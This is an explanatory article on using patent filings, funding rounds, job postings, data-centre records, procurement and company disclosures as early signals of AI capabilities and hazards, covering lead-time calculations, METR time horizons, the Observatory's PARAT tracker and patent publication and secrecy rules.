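# Patents, venture investment, hiring and procurement data as early signals of AI risk

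## What these records are and why they are scanned for AI risk

Companies that build AI systems, and the businesses and public bodies that buy them, create records when they file patent applications, raise money, advertise jobs, apply for building permits, sign purchase contracts and report to financial regulators. Some analysts collect these records to learn about an AI capability, or a danger it brings, before anyone uses the system. This is a branch of horizon scanning, the systematic search for early evidence of developments that may matter later.

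*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, examines the roles listed on the careers pages of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in March 2026. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, including one for an engineer to build imaging systems for a battery-powered portable product and one for a researcher to run AI models on the device itself. From these, Denain and Hutcheson inferred a portable gadget with a camera and its own AI chip. OpenAI also had seven openings in robotics and 21 related to designing its own chips. Google DeepMind had two for augmented-reality glasses and nine in robotics, which suggested a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. Companies rarely announce such products in research papers, so an analyst who read only papers would probably have learned little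 about the device or the chips.

Denain and Hutcheson point out that 20 job openings could mean a large team that is growing or a team that does not exist yet, and that one listing might lead to ten hires or none.

### The basic terms

A trace is a record that work on AI leaves behind and an outsider can find. Each of those 21 chip openings is a trace. A trace becomes an early signal when, before deployment, it changes an analyst's estimate of the probability of a capability or hazard. This depends partly on what the analyst already believed. Someone who had followed OpenAI's chip plans for a year would learn very little from one more opening.

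A capability is something an AI system can do, while a hazard is a way the system or its use could cause harm. A new capability often makes a hazard possible, so the two are easily confused. A robot hand that can grip a glass can also grip a knife, but the hazard depends on where the robot works, who controls it and what stops it.

Suppose an analyst reads the robotics openings and warns that household robots are a year away. If no robot appears, the warning was a false alarm. If a robot instead arrives without warning from a company whose hiring nobody was watching, that is a miss. An analyst who warns on weaker evidence will usually have fewer misses and more false alarms.

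"Deployment" usually means release to customers, but a company can use a model internally first. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report from November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most capable internal models are safe to release. According to that report, one option under debate is to keep future models for internal use only. Those models would have no launch date for an analyst to count backwards from.

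### Why research papers are an incomplete guide

Papers are still among the best sources on new AI methods, but the organisations with the strongest systems now disclose the least about them. Industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. The developers of several of the most resource-intensive systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, no longer disclose the training code, dataset size, training duration or number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Outsiders can still estimate how much computation went into training, and Stanford HAI finds that it has kept rising. Other records are useful mainly because a company can leave a number out of a paper more easily than it can hide its hardware.

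Companies still publish AI research. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) followed five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author has dropped notably since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Company papers have also become better documented. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found a 14% decline in the share of industry-funded papers since 2020, which it calls slight. Company publishing has changed less than one might expect, so the bigger problem for an analyst is probably which results companies choose to release.

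*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that a company can review work internally, publish what flatters its products and withhold what it knows about their harms, without faking any results. Its clearest precedent is tobacco research, so the paper offers better evidence that AI companies can do this than of how often they do. According to the paper, outsiders without access to internal records can seldom tell when a company is publishing selectively.

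The evidence on topics is firmer. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025. They compared five leading AI companies with six American universities and found that company research increasingly concentrates on pre-deployment work, such as testing and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Readers will therefore find less in that research about harm in everyday use.

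Outside evaluators can fill only part of the gap. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what they may publish, because the companies worry that the findings could reveal trade secrets.

Use can also begin without a published paper. *Promises of artificial intelligence in neuroradiology*, a 2020 review, searched vendors' websites and the medical literature for scientific validation of commercial AI applications for brain imaging. It found no information for 19 applications, 51% of the total, and a peer-reviewed publication for only 13. The review is old for this field and covers one area of medicine, but vendors were already offering these products to hospitals, and an analyst with only a database of papers would have missed many of them.

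### The records and the people who create them

People create these records for purposes other than warning the public about AI. A company or inventor files a patent application to gain the right to stop others from using an invention, and in exchange lets the patent office publish a description of it. Start-ups and their investors announce funding rounds mostly to attract attention, staff and more money, and commercial databases such as Crunchbase collect the announcements.

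Employers more or less have to describe a job in its posting to find people who can do it. OpenAI's careers page, for instance, has listed as many as 750 openings at once, including one for a silicon architect in its data-centre design group.

Evidence about computing capacity comes from chip makers' sales reports and from the applications that data centre builders file for permits and power connections. Outsiders also photograph the sites from above and combine the images with these applications, as Epoch AI does for its database of data centres. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, where one H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit performance of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

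Government agencies publish tenders and contract awards because procurement rules require them to let suppliers compete and to account for the money. Company disclosures come in two main kinds. The law requires companies that sell shares to the public to file reports with securities regulators. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, publish safety documents about their models, sometimes because the law requires it and sometimes under their own policies.

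The motive behind a record is a rough guide to how far to trust it. An executive who misstates a material fact in a securities filing risks a lawsuit or prosecution, while a founder who exaggerates a product's abilities when announcing a funding round risks little. Job postings fall somewhere between, since a false description would attract the wrong applicants, but an employer can still leave out revealing details.

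### Three questions that get confused

An analyst might want to know whether a capability is coming, who will have it, or whether it will do harm. These questions need different evidence, but the field's terms don't clearly separate them. In techUK's *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025), a piece by the UK's Government Office for Science broadly defines a technology surprise as "a disruptive and unexpected development in science or technology". This definition combines whether and when something arrives ("unexpected") with what it does to people afterwards ("disruptive"), and an analyst could be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

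The records are at their best on who. Somebody has to apply for the patent, employ the engineer or sign the contract, so a name is nearly always attached. On the other two questions they vary a good deal:

| Record | Is the capability coming? | Who will have it? | Will it do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent application | Somebody thought the idea worth protecting; it may never work | Applicant and inventors | Little beyond the intended use |
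| Funding round | Investors are betting on it | The company and its backers | Almost nothing |
| Job posting | The employer wants to build it; progress is unclear | The employer, often the team | Little, unless the job itself concerns safety or a sensitive customer |
| Computing capacity | Sets a limit on what the owner can train or run | The owner of the site, not always the user | Nothing directly |
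| Government contract | A buyer expects the product to work | Both supplier and agency | Often the intended use, and so who is exposed |
| Company disclosure | Occasionally plans or test results | The company | Risks that the company must report or chooses to |

A weak-signals scan by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ranks the ten leading organisations in each emerging technology and finds that Chinese and American ones appear most often. The rankings are useful for identifying who leads, but a reader could easily mistake them for a forecast of which technologies will work.

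Epoch AI ran into the same limit when it studied Chinese job postings. Some postings mentioned chips from outside the usual Western suppliers, which *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) treats as a "smoking gun" for ByteDance's interest in other kinds of computing hardware. It adds that the postings do not reveal how much closer the companies are to doing without Western chips. A job advertisement is mainly evidence of interest, and a company interested in designing chips may still be far from succeeding.

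Harm is the hardest of the three because it depends so much on what happens after the record exists, including who gets access, which safeguards hold and how people come to rely on the system. Government contracts are a partial exception, since a contract for software to rank welfare claims identifies the people at risk fairly well. For other records, collecting more of the same type will not settle what harm could follow, so people have to judge it. *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposes a method that combines scanning with this kind of judgement. Scanning comes first and draws on patent analysis, forecasts by large groups of people and generative AI. Experts then work out the possible consequences with structured exercises, such as cross-impact analysis, which estimates how one event would change the odds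 of another, and imagined future "Risk-Worlds".

### Who does the scanning

Governments do much of this scanning. OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by bodies ranging from government units to international initiatives. The German research institute Fraunhofer ISI contributed to the review and describes in its *Scan of scans* how it gathered 64 openly available scans and helped classify the organisations that produce them.

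Most of this work covers more than AI risk. The OECD's key technologies include advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering, and AI is also used as a tool for scanning. The review describes early signals as difficult to interpret and calls for robust standards. That concern seems justified. The total of 129 exercises is good evidence that governments find scanning worth paying for, but it measures activity, not accuracy.

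Work on AI companies in particular comes more from research groups, such as Epoch AI and the Emerging Technology Observatory, a free public platform that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) launched in 2022.

### The Observatory's company tracker

The best-known attempt to bring together several kinds of data on individual companies is the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* (PARAT), released in June 2024. It gave counts of AI papers, AI patents and AI workers for 691 companies, including the whole S&P 500 index of large American firms, the biggest technology companies and a selection of generative AI start-ups.

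At launch, the Observatory suggested questions for users to try, nearly all of them about who was active in AI. One was which companies had many AI patents but very few research publications. This may be the most useful of these questions for someone scanning for risk, because it identifies companies whose work they would miss by reading only papers.

Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* explains how PARAT produced its counts. Machine-learning models identified the AI papers in a collection of over 280 million scholarly articles, and each company with an author on a paper got full credit for it. Keywords and patent-office classification codes identified the AI patents. PARAT counted each patent family (the documents that protect one invention, in one or more countries) as a single patent. The workforce figures came from public LinkedIn profiles, which the data company Revelio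 Labs had sorted into about 1,000 standard roles. PARAT counted people as AI workers if they had a role in data science or technical research and, where the role required a degree, had one in a relevant subject. These figures count people already in their jobs, so they would reflect a new project later than job postings would, although the Observatory described them as data on hiring.

The Observatory acknowledged that the tracker could capture only what companies and their employees made public, and that the companies in it were not a representative sample. LinkedIn is less popular in many countries than in the United States, and China and Russia block it, so the documentation urges "extreme caution" with workforce figures from abroad. In the table of companies, Alibaba ranked sixth for AI papers but 118th for AI workers, and Tencent ranked second for AI patents but 38th for AI workers.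 These low workforce ranks are far more likely to reflect missing LinkedIn profiles than a shortage of engineers.

The other weakness was delay, which matters more for early warning. Patent offices often release information on filings months or years after they are made. PARAT measured recent growth in patenting over the last three years of complete data, which the Observatory said typically meant a period three to six years in the past. In the final version of the data, from October 2025, "recent" growth therefore refers to roughly 2019 to 2022, mostly before the release of ChatGPT. The delay distorts the data most for companies that are new or have only recently turned to AI, which are the ones people scanning for risk would most like to find.

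The Observatory's user guide also warns against using PARAT on its own to rank companies or judge how capable they are. Some users have probably done so anyway, because PARAT's table is sortable and shows a rank beside every number.

The Observatory shut PARAT and archived its data on 11 May 2026. The workforce data had stopped updating in late 2024, and the full dataset was last updated on 14 October 2025. The files are still free to download. In December 2026 the Observatory still offered a tracker of AI research, patents and investment by country, a map of patents, and a tool for following technology workers across US regions, but it had no tool that combined data on papers, patents and workforce for each company. An analyst who wants that combination today has to start from the archived files and rebuild the recent years from the original sources.

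## Choosing what to watch and estimating how early it can show

A scan for AI risk works better when it starts from a hazard than from a database. An analyst who searches job postings for anything interesting will always find something, most of it unrelated to any harm. Starting from a hazard means naming it, working out what an organisation would need to create it, and then looking for evidence of each need.

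The hazard should be a specific event, such as "a large employer scores its staff's moods with software", rather than a broad topic such as "AI at work". Somebody can then check whether the event had happened by a given date, and whether a warning came early, came late or was a false alarm.

### From a hazard to its traces

Nearly every project needs people, chips, money, customers and some legal protection for its inventions. The table applies these needs to three hazards. AI that automates AI research could produce new capabilities faster than anyone can test them. Software that infers emotions from faces, voices or typing could lead an employer to punish a worker for an emotion the worker did not feel. Military targeting aids, which suggest to soldiers what or whom to strike, can suggest the wrong target or rush the person who should check it.

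| Need | AI that automates AI research | Systems that infer emotions at work | Military targeting aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Postings for engineers to build agents that design and run experiments | Postings for specialists in facial expression, voice analysis or body sensors | Postings that combine image recognition with a security clearance |
| Chips | Permits and power connections for very large data centres | Almost none; rented servers are enough | Orders for rugged computers that run models in the field |
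| Money | Very large funding rounds; spending plans in securities filings | Small rounds for start-ups in "wellbeing" or "engagement" software | Investment by defence funds; lines in military budgets |
| Customers | Often none, since the developer uses the system itself | Sales pages, customer stories, tenders for call-centre software | Tenders and contract awards, unless classified |
| Legal protection | Few patents, because secrecy protects training methods better | Patent applications on reading mood from a face or voice | Patent applications on target recognition, unless a government keeps them secret |

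Some of these cells are nearly empty, for different reasons. A developer that automates its own research needs no outside customer, so it never has to advertise the system or sign a contract for it. That leaves the company's disclosures, which can be thin. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. Nobody will find an emotion-inference start-up through its chips, but it has to persuade employers to buy, so its sales material is probably the best place to look.

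A trace is worth watching if the project could hardly do without the thing that produces it, and if few harmless projects would leave the same trace. Traces often meet only one of these conditions. Large-scale automated research needs a big data centre, but a company would build the same one to serve a chatbot. A job posting for someone to build research agents is much more specific, but the company could transfer an engineer from another team instead. Analysts can measure how strongly a trace suggests a hazard with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the trace is with and without the hazard. As a rough rule, specific traces are better grounds for suspicion, while the absence of an indispensable one helps rule a hazard out.

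### Usable lead time

A good trace may still come too late. The time that a warning leaves for action is:

*usable lead time = date of deployment or harm − date of the event recorded − publication delay − analysis time*

Suppose a company files a patent application 36 months before it launches a product. The patent office publishes it after the usual 18 months, and an analyst needs another month to understand it, which leaves 17 months of warning. The company also advertises for launch engineers six months before the launch. The posting is public at once and takes two weeks to analyse, which leaves five and a half months. The patent gives the earlier warning despite its delay. But if the company files only 12 months before the launch, the analyst won't understand the patent until seven months after the launch, while the posting still gives five and a half months of warning. A source with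 a long delay can therefore give useful warning of slow projects but not of fast ones.

Anthropic's share offering provided a real positive case in November 2026, but with a short lead time. The company's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress by AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in the filing for the offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra discussed the statement on 6 November, and on 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. The usable lead time was four days, counted from 6 November because the original statement had been filed,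 published and analysed by then.

An example from the same week has a negative lead time. METR's assessment covers October 2026 and was published on 5 November. A day later, Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. If the harmful event is the acceleration itself, it had begun by 31 October. Publication took another five days and analysis one more, so the usable lead time was minus six days at best. Some of METR's staff had worked on the investigation for months, so even deep access to the company gave no advance warning by this measure.

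Most of the difference between plus four and minus six comes from the choice of end date. The amended filing was an announcement, and Anthropic said it was based on what the company expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Someone who cares about the effects of those future models would choose a later end date and get a longer lead time. Because this choice can change the result so much, an analyst should fix the end date before looking at the evidence. In a live scan, the end date is itself a forecast, so the result should be a range of lead times, part of which may be negative.

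### What a delay costs when AI moves quickly

Eighteen months can mean very different things in different industries. For AI, the best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. It reflects how difficult a task the model can complete, not how long the model can run.

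METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the length of task the best model can manage doubles about every 3.6 months, on tasks that are largely software. At that rate, it doubles five times, a 32-fold increase, in the 18 months between the filing of a patent application and its publication. If the best model could manage a one-hour task when a company filed its application, the best model on the day of publication could manage a task of about 32 hours.

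Analysis also adds delay. According to METR, a single time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. At the current pace, horizons grow by about 9% in two weeks, which is tolerable. If an analyst takes three months over a report, horizons go through most of a doubling in that time.

The factor of 32 depends on the doubling time, and small errors in the doubling time compound. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and for failed human attempts, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the true doubling time is within 10% of 3.6 months, the growth over 18 months is between 23-fold and 47-fold. The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler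 could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

A more serious doubt is whether the trend holds outside tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A constant gap of that size would not change the factor of 32, because both horizons would still double at the same rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. Four months of data from one company can't settle the matter, but they suggest that 32 is too high for messy work.

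Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of them useful. Inventing a good evaluation is close to what automated AI research would require. For that hazard, 32 is a reasonable figure for the coding but probably too high for choosing what to study.

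The time horizon is a poor guide to when the other two hazards could cause harm, because the pace of purchasing matters more for them than the pace of model improvement. A system that infers emotions can do harm with fairly old technology as soon as an employer buys it, and a targeting aid has to get through military procurement. An 18-month delay could still be too long for either.

### Papers, patents and news have no fixed order

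Forecasters once hoped to judge how far a technology had come from the sequence of records it left. In 1997 Watts and Porter proposed a set of "technology life cycle indicators" that matched each stage to a database. Basic research would show in the Science Citation Index, applied research in the Engineering Index, development in US patents, application in newspapers, and effects on society in the business and popular press. If the order held, an analyst who saw papers but no patents would know that there was still time before the technology came into use. *A review of selected recent advances in technological forecasting* (Martino, 2003) covered data mining of this general kind, among other subjects.

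Järvenpää, Mäkinen and Seppänen (2011), in *Patent and publishing activity sequence over a technology's life cycle*, tested the order on biodiesel, the blue light-emitting diode (LED) and laser cladding, which coats metal to protect it. They searched titles and headlines up to 2008 and recorded the year of the first match in each database. They used Compendex, the successor to the Engineering Index, to represent applied research.

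| First mention in | Biodiesel | Laser cladding | Blue LED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science Citation Index | 1992 | 1980 | 1975 |
| Compendex | 1992 | 1981 | 1976 |
| US patents | 1995 | 1993 | 1988 |
| English-language news | 1992 | 2006 | 1983 |

Only laser cladding followed the predicted order. Biodiesel appeared in the news in the same year as in journals and three years before it appeared in patents. The blue LED was in the news five years before the first US patent with the term in its title. An analyst working at the time would have seen the patents later than the table shows, because it dates them by application, not publication.

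Järvenpää and colleagues suggest that the order may hold when science drives a technology, as it did with laser cladding. Biodiesel, by contrast, grew out of conventional methods, with farming organisations and a good deal of politics behind it. This explanation is plausible, but three technologies are too few to establish it. Even the evidence from laser cladding, where the order held, is fragile, because the search of titles found only 11 US patents. Other researchers, who searched beyond titles and added European and Japanese databases, found 580 patent records, some of which may well predate 1993.

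There are also theoretical reasons to doubt a fixed order. Kürtössy's article on patent indicators notes that a technical concept and its industrial development can come before the theory that explains them, and that inventors produce patents through almost all of a technology's life. A new patent could therefore belong to an early or a late stage. *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (Ghaemmaghami, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2022) treats papers and patents as informative at different times and levels, and combines them instead of waiting for one to follow the other. It also reports that researchers disagree about which attributes make a technology "emerging".

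Järvenpää and colleagues conclude that analysts can determine the order in which signals appear only afterwards. In AI, a frontier developer may also never publish the paper that is expected to come first. An analyst who waits for that paper before taking a job posting or a contract seriously could wait until after deployment.

### Why a list of successes gives no false-alarm rate

If the order varies, perhaps a large enough body of text can still show how technologies usually spread. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, offer the most ambitious evidence of this kind. They began with about three million US patents by American inventors, filed from 1976 to 2014, and collected every two-word phrase that appeared at least twice in a patent. They then narrowed down these 17 million phrases:

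- Removing phrases already in use before 1970 left 1.5 million.
- Keeping only phrases whose patents had together gathered at least 1,000 citations, adjusted for field and year, left 36,563.
- Matching phrases to Wikipedia pages that describe technologies left 4,277.
- Requiring a period of rapid growth in patenting after 1976 left 1,899, which they grouped into 1,286 technologies.

The researchers searched online job postings from 2010 to 2019 for these phrases and found 51 million that mentioned at least one. Companies tend to describe themselves in the first and last 50 words of a posting, so the researchers cut those words. After that cut, 91% of mentions in a hand check of 1,000 postings concerned a task for the employee.

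An early scan can reasonably concentrate on specialised openings in a few cities, because the early jobs in a new technology are concentrated there. Silicon Valley and the corridor from Boston to Washington produced 56% of the technologies with the greatest economic impact. In the year a technology emerged, an estimated 57.1% of the jobs connected with it required a degree, at a time when about 30% of Americans surveyed had one. Hiring then spread very slowly to other places and to less qualified workers. By the time ordinary employers mention a technology in their job advertisements, it is usually too late for the mention to serve as a warning.

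The study's dates are less helpful for early warning. A phrase's "emergence year" is the first year in which it reaches 100 citation-weighted patents and after which patenting grows by at least 10% a year for five years. Digital video has an emergence year of 1986 because its growth continued through 1991. Kalyani and colleagues also smooth the counts with a five-year average centred on each year, so the figure for 1991 depends on patents filed up to 1993. Even with instant publication and analysis, an analyst could not have used the rule to identify digital video's emergence until about 1993, which is a lead time of about minus seven years. The citation weights add more hindsight because they count citations up to 2018.

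The Wikipedia step also removes many of the failures needed to calculate a false-alarm rate. People usually write an encyclopedia page about a technology after it has attracted attention, so a phrase that looked promising in 1995 and then disappeared is less likely to have one. If a rule flagged 200 phrases in 1995, and only the 20 that turned out to matter had Wikipedia pages, the final list would contain no failures. The rule would look perfect even though nine in ten of its warnings had been false.

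The filter may also remove some of the technologies that a risk analyst most wants to see. To exclude phrases such as "greenhouse gases", which name a problem rather than an invention, Kalyani and colleagues rejected any page with a section heading that contained words such as "problems", "adverse effects" or "risk assessment". A technology whose page has a section on its harms could fail that test. This isn't a fault in their study, which set out to examine how jobs spread. To measure false alarms, someone would have to apply a rule to the 1.5 million phrases using only what was public in 1995, then follow every phrase it flagged.

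### When patents seem to lead papers by eight years

Lead-lag statistics estimate how far one series, such as quarterly counts of papers, runs ahead of or behind another, such as quarterly counts of patents, by finding the shift in time at which the two match best. Bin Ramli (2026), in *Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis*, did this with 20,000 preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review) and 10,000 US patent records. Software sorted the documents into eight topics by the similarity of their text. For each topic, Bin Ramli tried every shift up to 40 quarters in either direction and kept the one with the highest correlation.

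Patents peaked before research in all eight topics. The lead ranged from 10 quarters for statistical machine learning to 32 quarters, or eight years, for neural network layers. An eight-year lead is hard to believe in a field where researchers often post results as soon as they have them. Bin Ramli limits the finding to "this specific streaming sample", and the sample could easily have produced it.

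One likely cause is that the two series end differently. The patents stop in 2025, and counts for the most recent years are probably low because many applications were not yet public. The preprints run into 2026 and rise sharply at the end, which Bin Ramli attributes to recent indexing updates. A very large final peak can dominate a correlation, so the best match tends to be the one that lines up the patent peak with it. If preprints on a topic peak in the second quarter of 2026, the method gives a patent lead of 32 quarters when patents peak in the second quarter of 2018 and 10 quarters when they peak in late 2023. Ordinary gaps in coverage could therefore explain the whole range of leads.

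How the records were sampled may also matter. Bin Ramli streamed them from two existing datasets and does not describe a random draw. If either dataset is sorted by date or field, the first 10,000 or 20,000 records will over-represent some years. The topics are also a weak point, because the software separated preprints from patents very clearly, perhaps by their style. A topic made up mostly of patents might contain only a handful of preprints, too few for their timing to mean much.

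Long shifts also leave little data to compare. The preprints run from 2016 into the third quarter of 2026, about 43 quarters, so a shift of 32 quarters (eight years) leaves an overlap of only about 11. Before believing such a result, an analyst should cut both series to the same complete years, sample the records at random and check whether the lead remains, though I would be surprised if a lead of eight years did.

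Bin Ramli also used data from Epoch AI to test whether growth in the number of preprints predicts growth in the computation used to train the largest AI models. The method, a Granger test, checks whether past values of one series improve a forecast of another. Past preprint growth did not significantly improve the forecast for any of the eight topics. The p-values, which give the chance of a result at least this strong if the preprints had no predictive value, ranged from 0.14 for data engineering to 0.81 for large language models, all well above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

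This is a useful warning against treating a surge of papers as a sign that a bigger model is coming, but it is weaker evidence that papers contain no such information. The test looked back only two quarters, relied on about ten years of noisy data, and used the same preprint counts with the same artificial rise in 2026. It also ignored who wrote the papers, and one paper from a frontier developer could contain more information about its next model than many papers from elsewhere.

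## Reading patent filings

Patent applications become public late, but they describe an intended use in far more detail than a job posting or a funding announcement. In July 2026 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) published an application from Meta for a system that listens to people throughout the day and infers their emotions. The application is a useful example, partly because at least one news outlet misread it.

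### What an application contains

A patent application has two main parts. The description explains how the invention works and usually suggests many variations. The claims are numbered sentences that define what the applicant wants the right to stop others from making, using or selling. A cover page gives the applicant (usually a company), the inventors and the priority date, which is the date of the earliest application the filing relies on.

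According to The Hacker News (2026), Meta describes a device, such as smart glasses, a watch or a home speaker, that records and transcribes speech. A machine-learning model estimates the speaker's mood from the words and from tone, pace, sighs and laughter. The system links each estimate to a time, place and activity, and summarizes the person's patterns over a day or a month. One sample summary reads: "You sigh most frequently before bed, and you're happiest when with friends." Some versions also use pupil size, blink rate and the posts a person views or likes.

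Meta's application has 20 claims. The three independent claims, which stand on their own, cover only emotional analysis. Real-time fitness coaching, which the title also mentions, appears only in dependent claims, which add details to other claims. Meta is therefore asking for rights over this way of inferring emotions, whether or not it is used in a fitness product. Someone who read only the title might take the invention for an exercise aid.

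### Why publication takes 18 months

US law requires the patent office to publish an application promptly after 18 months from the earliest filing date on which the application relies (OpenJurist, *35 USC 122*). Other large patent offices use the same period. An applicant has 12 months after a first filing to apply in other countries and keep the original date, and the offices then need time to prepare the publication. BlueIron IP's *What is the projected publication date for a patent application?* quotes the USPTO's more exact rule, under which the office normally publishes 18 months after the earliest date or 14 weeks after it mails the filing receipt, whichever is later, and always on a Thursday.

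Meta began with a provisional application in December 2024. A provisional application secures a filing date, but the USPTO neither examines nor publishes it, and the applicant has 12 months to file a full application. According to eWeek's *Meta Patent Describes AI Wearable That Could Track Emotions* (2026), Meta filed the full application on 16 December 2025, and the USPTO published it on Thursday, 2 July 2026. These dates fit the 18-month publication rule. If Meta kept to the 12 months, it filed the provisional on or after 16 December 2024, so the 18 months ended in the second half of June 2026.

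The true delay, counted from the priority date, is about 18 months. An analyst who counted from the full application would get six and a half months and think the idea was a year newer than it was. If Meta launched the system in July 2027, someone who read the application the week it was published would have about a year of usable lead time.

The USPTO had only published Meta's application for this patent when The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta "has been granted" it. The office publishes applications whether or not an examiner later approves them. The number, US 2026/0182881, identifies the document as an application because it begins with a year, while granted US patents have a plain serial number. An analyst should look up the number at the patent office before repeating a date or legal status from the press.

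### Applications that stay secret

The USPTO does not publish applications that are no longer pending, so a company that abandons an application within 18 months of filing can keep it secret.

A US applicant can also ask for an application to be kept secret until the patent is granted. According to USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, the applicant must make the request at filing and certify that it has not sought, and will not seek, protection for the invention anywhere that requires publication after 18 months. An applicant who is undecided about foreign protection does not qualify. One who later decides to file abroad must withdraw the request before doing so or notify the office within 45 days afterwards. A company that hopes to sell a product in Europe, China or Japan would therefore have to give up patent protection for the invention there to keep its application secret.

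Few applicants seem to have chosen secrecy. Graham and Hegde's *Disclosing patents' secrets* examined the 1.8 million US applications filed from 1996 to 2005 that had become patents by mid-2012. About 7% of applicants kept their inventions secret while they waited for a decision, according to a summary by NYU Stern. Georgia Tech reports that even among applicants since 2000 who wanted no foreign protection, and so were free to choose secrecy, about 85% allowed publication. The data are old and include only successful applications, so the study omits any that were kept secret and then refused. Analysts searching patent filings wouldn't find those applications either.

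Governments can impose secrecy too. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) explains that when the head of an interested government agency considers publication harmful to national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order. The order lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed. While it is in force, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent. Some orders mainly restrict exports, while others require the applicant to treat the invention as classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* points out that an order can cover an invention that a private company owns and developed without government support.

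The USPTO imposed 356 new secrecy orders in fiscal 2024, up from 125 the year before and 45 in fiscal 2020, according to the table in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 orders were in force. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the number of applications at about 600,000 a year, so new orders in 2024 affected only about one application in 1,700. (IPWatchdog's figure of about 50 orders a year fits 2020 better than 2024.) But the orders were concentrated, with the Navy and the Air Force sponsoring 281 of the 356. The table does not separate AI from other technologies, but a search for military targeting aids will probably miss some of the most relevant applications.

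### Building a search

Most searches combine keywords with patent-office classes, as PARAT's did. In *Patent Applications as Glimpses into the Sociotechnical Imaginary*, Karizat, Vinson and colleagues (2024) did this for emotion AI, software that infers or influences people's emotions. They took US applications in the computing class, G06, and searched the abstracts for phrases such as "emotion recognition", "mood detection" and "mental health". They left out "affect" on its own, a technical term for emotion, because its everyday meaning brought in unrelated inventions.

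The search produced 1,163 applications, and Karizat and colleagues kept 879 after checking them by hand. They then sorted these by field of use, which left 58 for technologies that monitored or claimed to detect emotions or mental health conditions. Checking by hand removes irrelevant results but doesn't find applications the search could have missed, such as one whose abstract mentioned only "stress levels", as the researchers more or less acknowledge.

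A trained classifier can find relevant documents that use unexpected words. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* describes the USPTO's classifier, which uses a language model adapted to patents to identify US patents and applications that involve AI. Its developers gave it extra training on borderline cases and tested it on documents that it and its predecessor had classified differently. In that test, 68% of the documents it labelled as AI were correctly labelled (its precision). It found 79% of the AI documents (its recall), compared with 21% for the old version.

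The test tended to understate precision because it contained only disputed cases, and to overstate recall because it could not include AI patents that both versions had missed. The percentages are also consistent with a test of as few as 30 documents. A classifier like this is good enough for studying broad trends, but for a specific hazard an analyst still has to read the patents it finds and try a few searches with different terms.

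### From documents to inventions

The next step is to group the documents into patent families and count each family once. The family's earliest priority date is the best available date for the idea. Later members can still be worth reading, because the applicant may have changed the claims.

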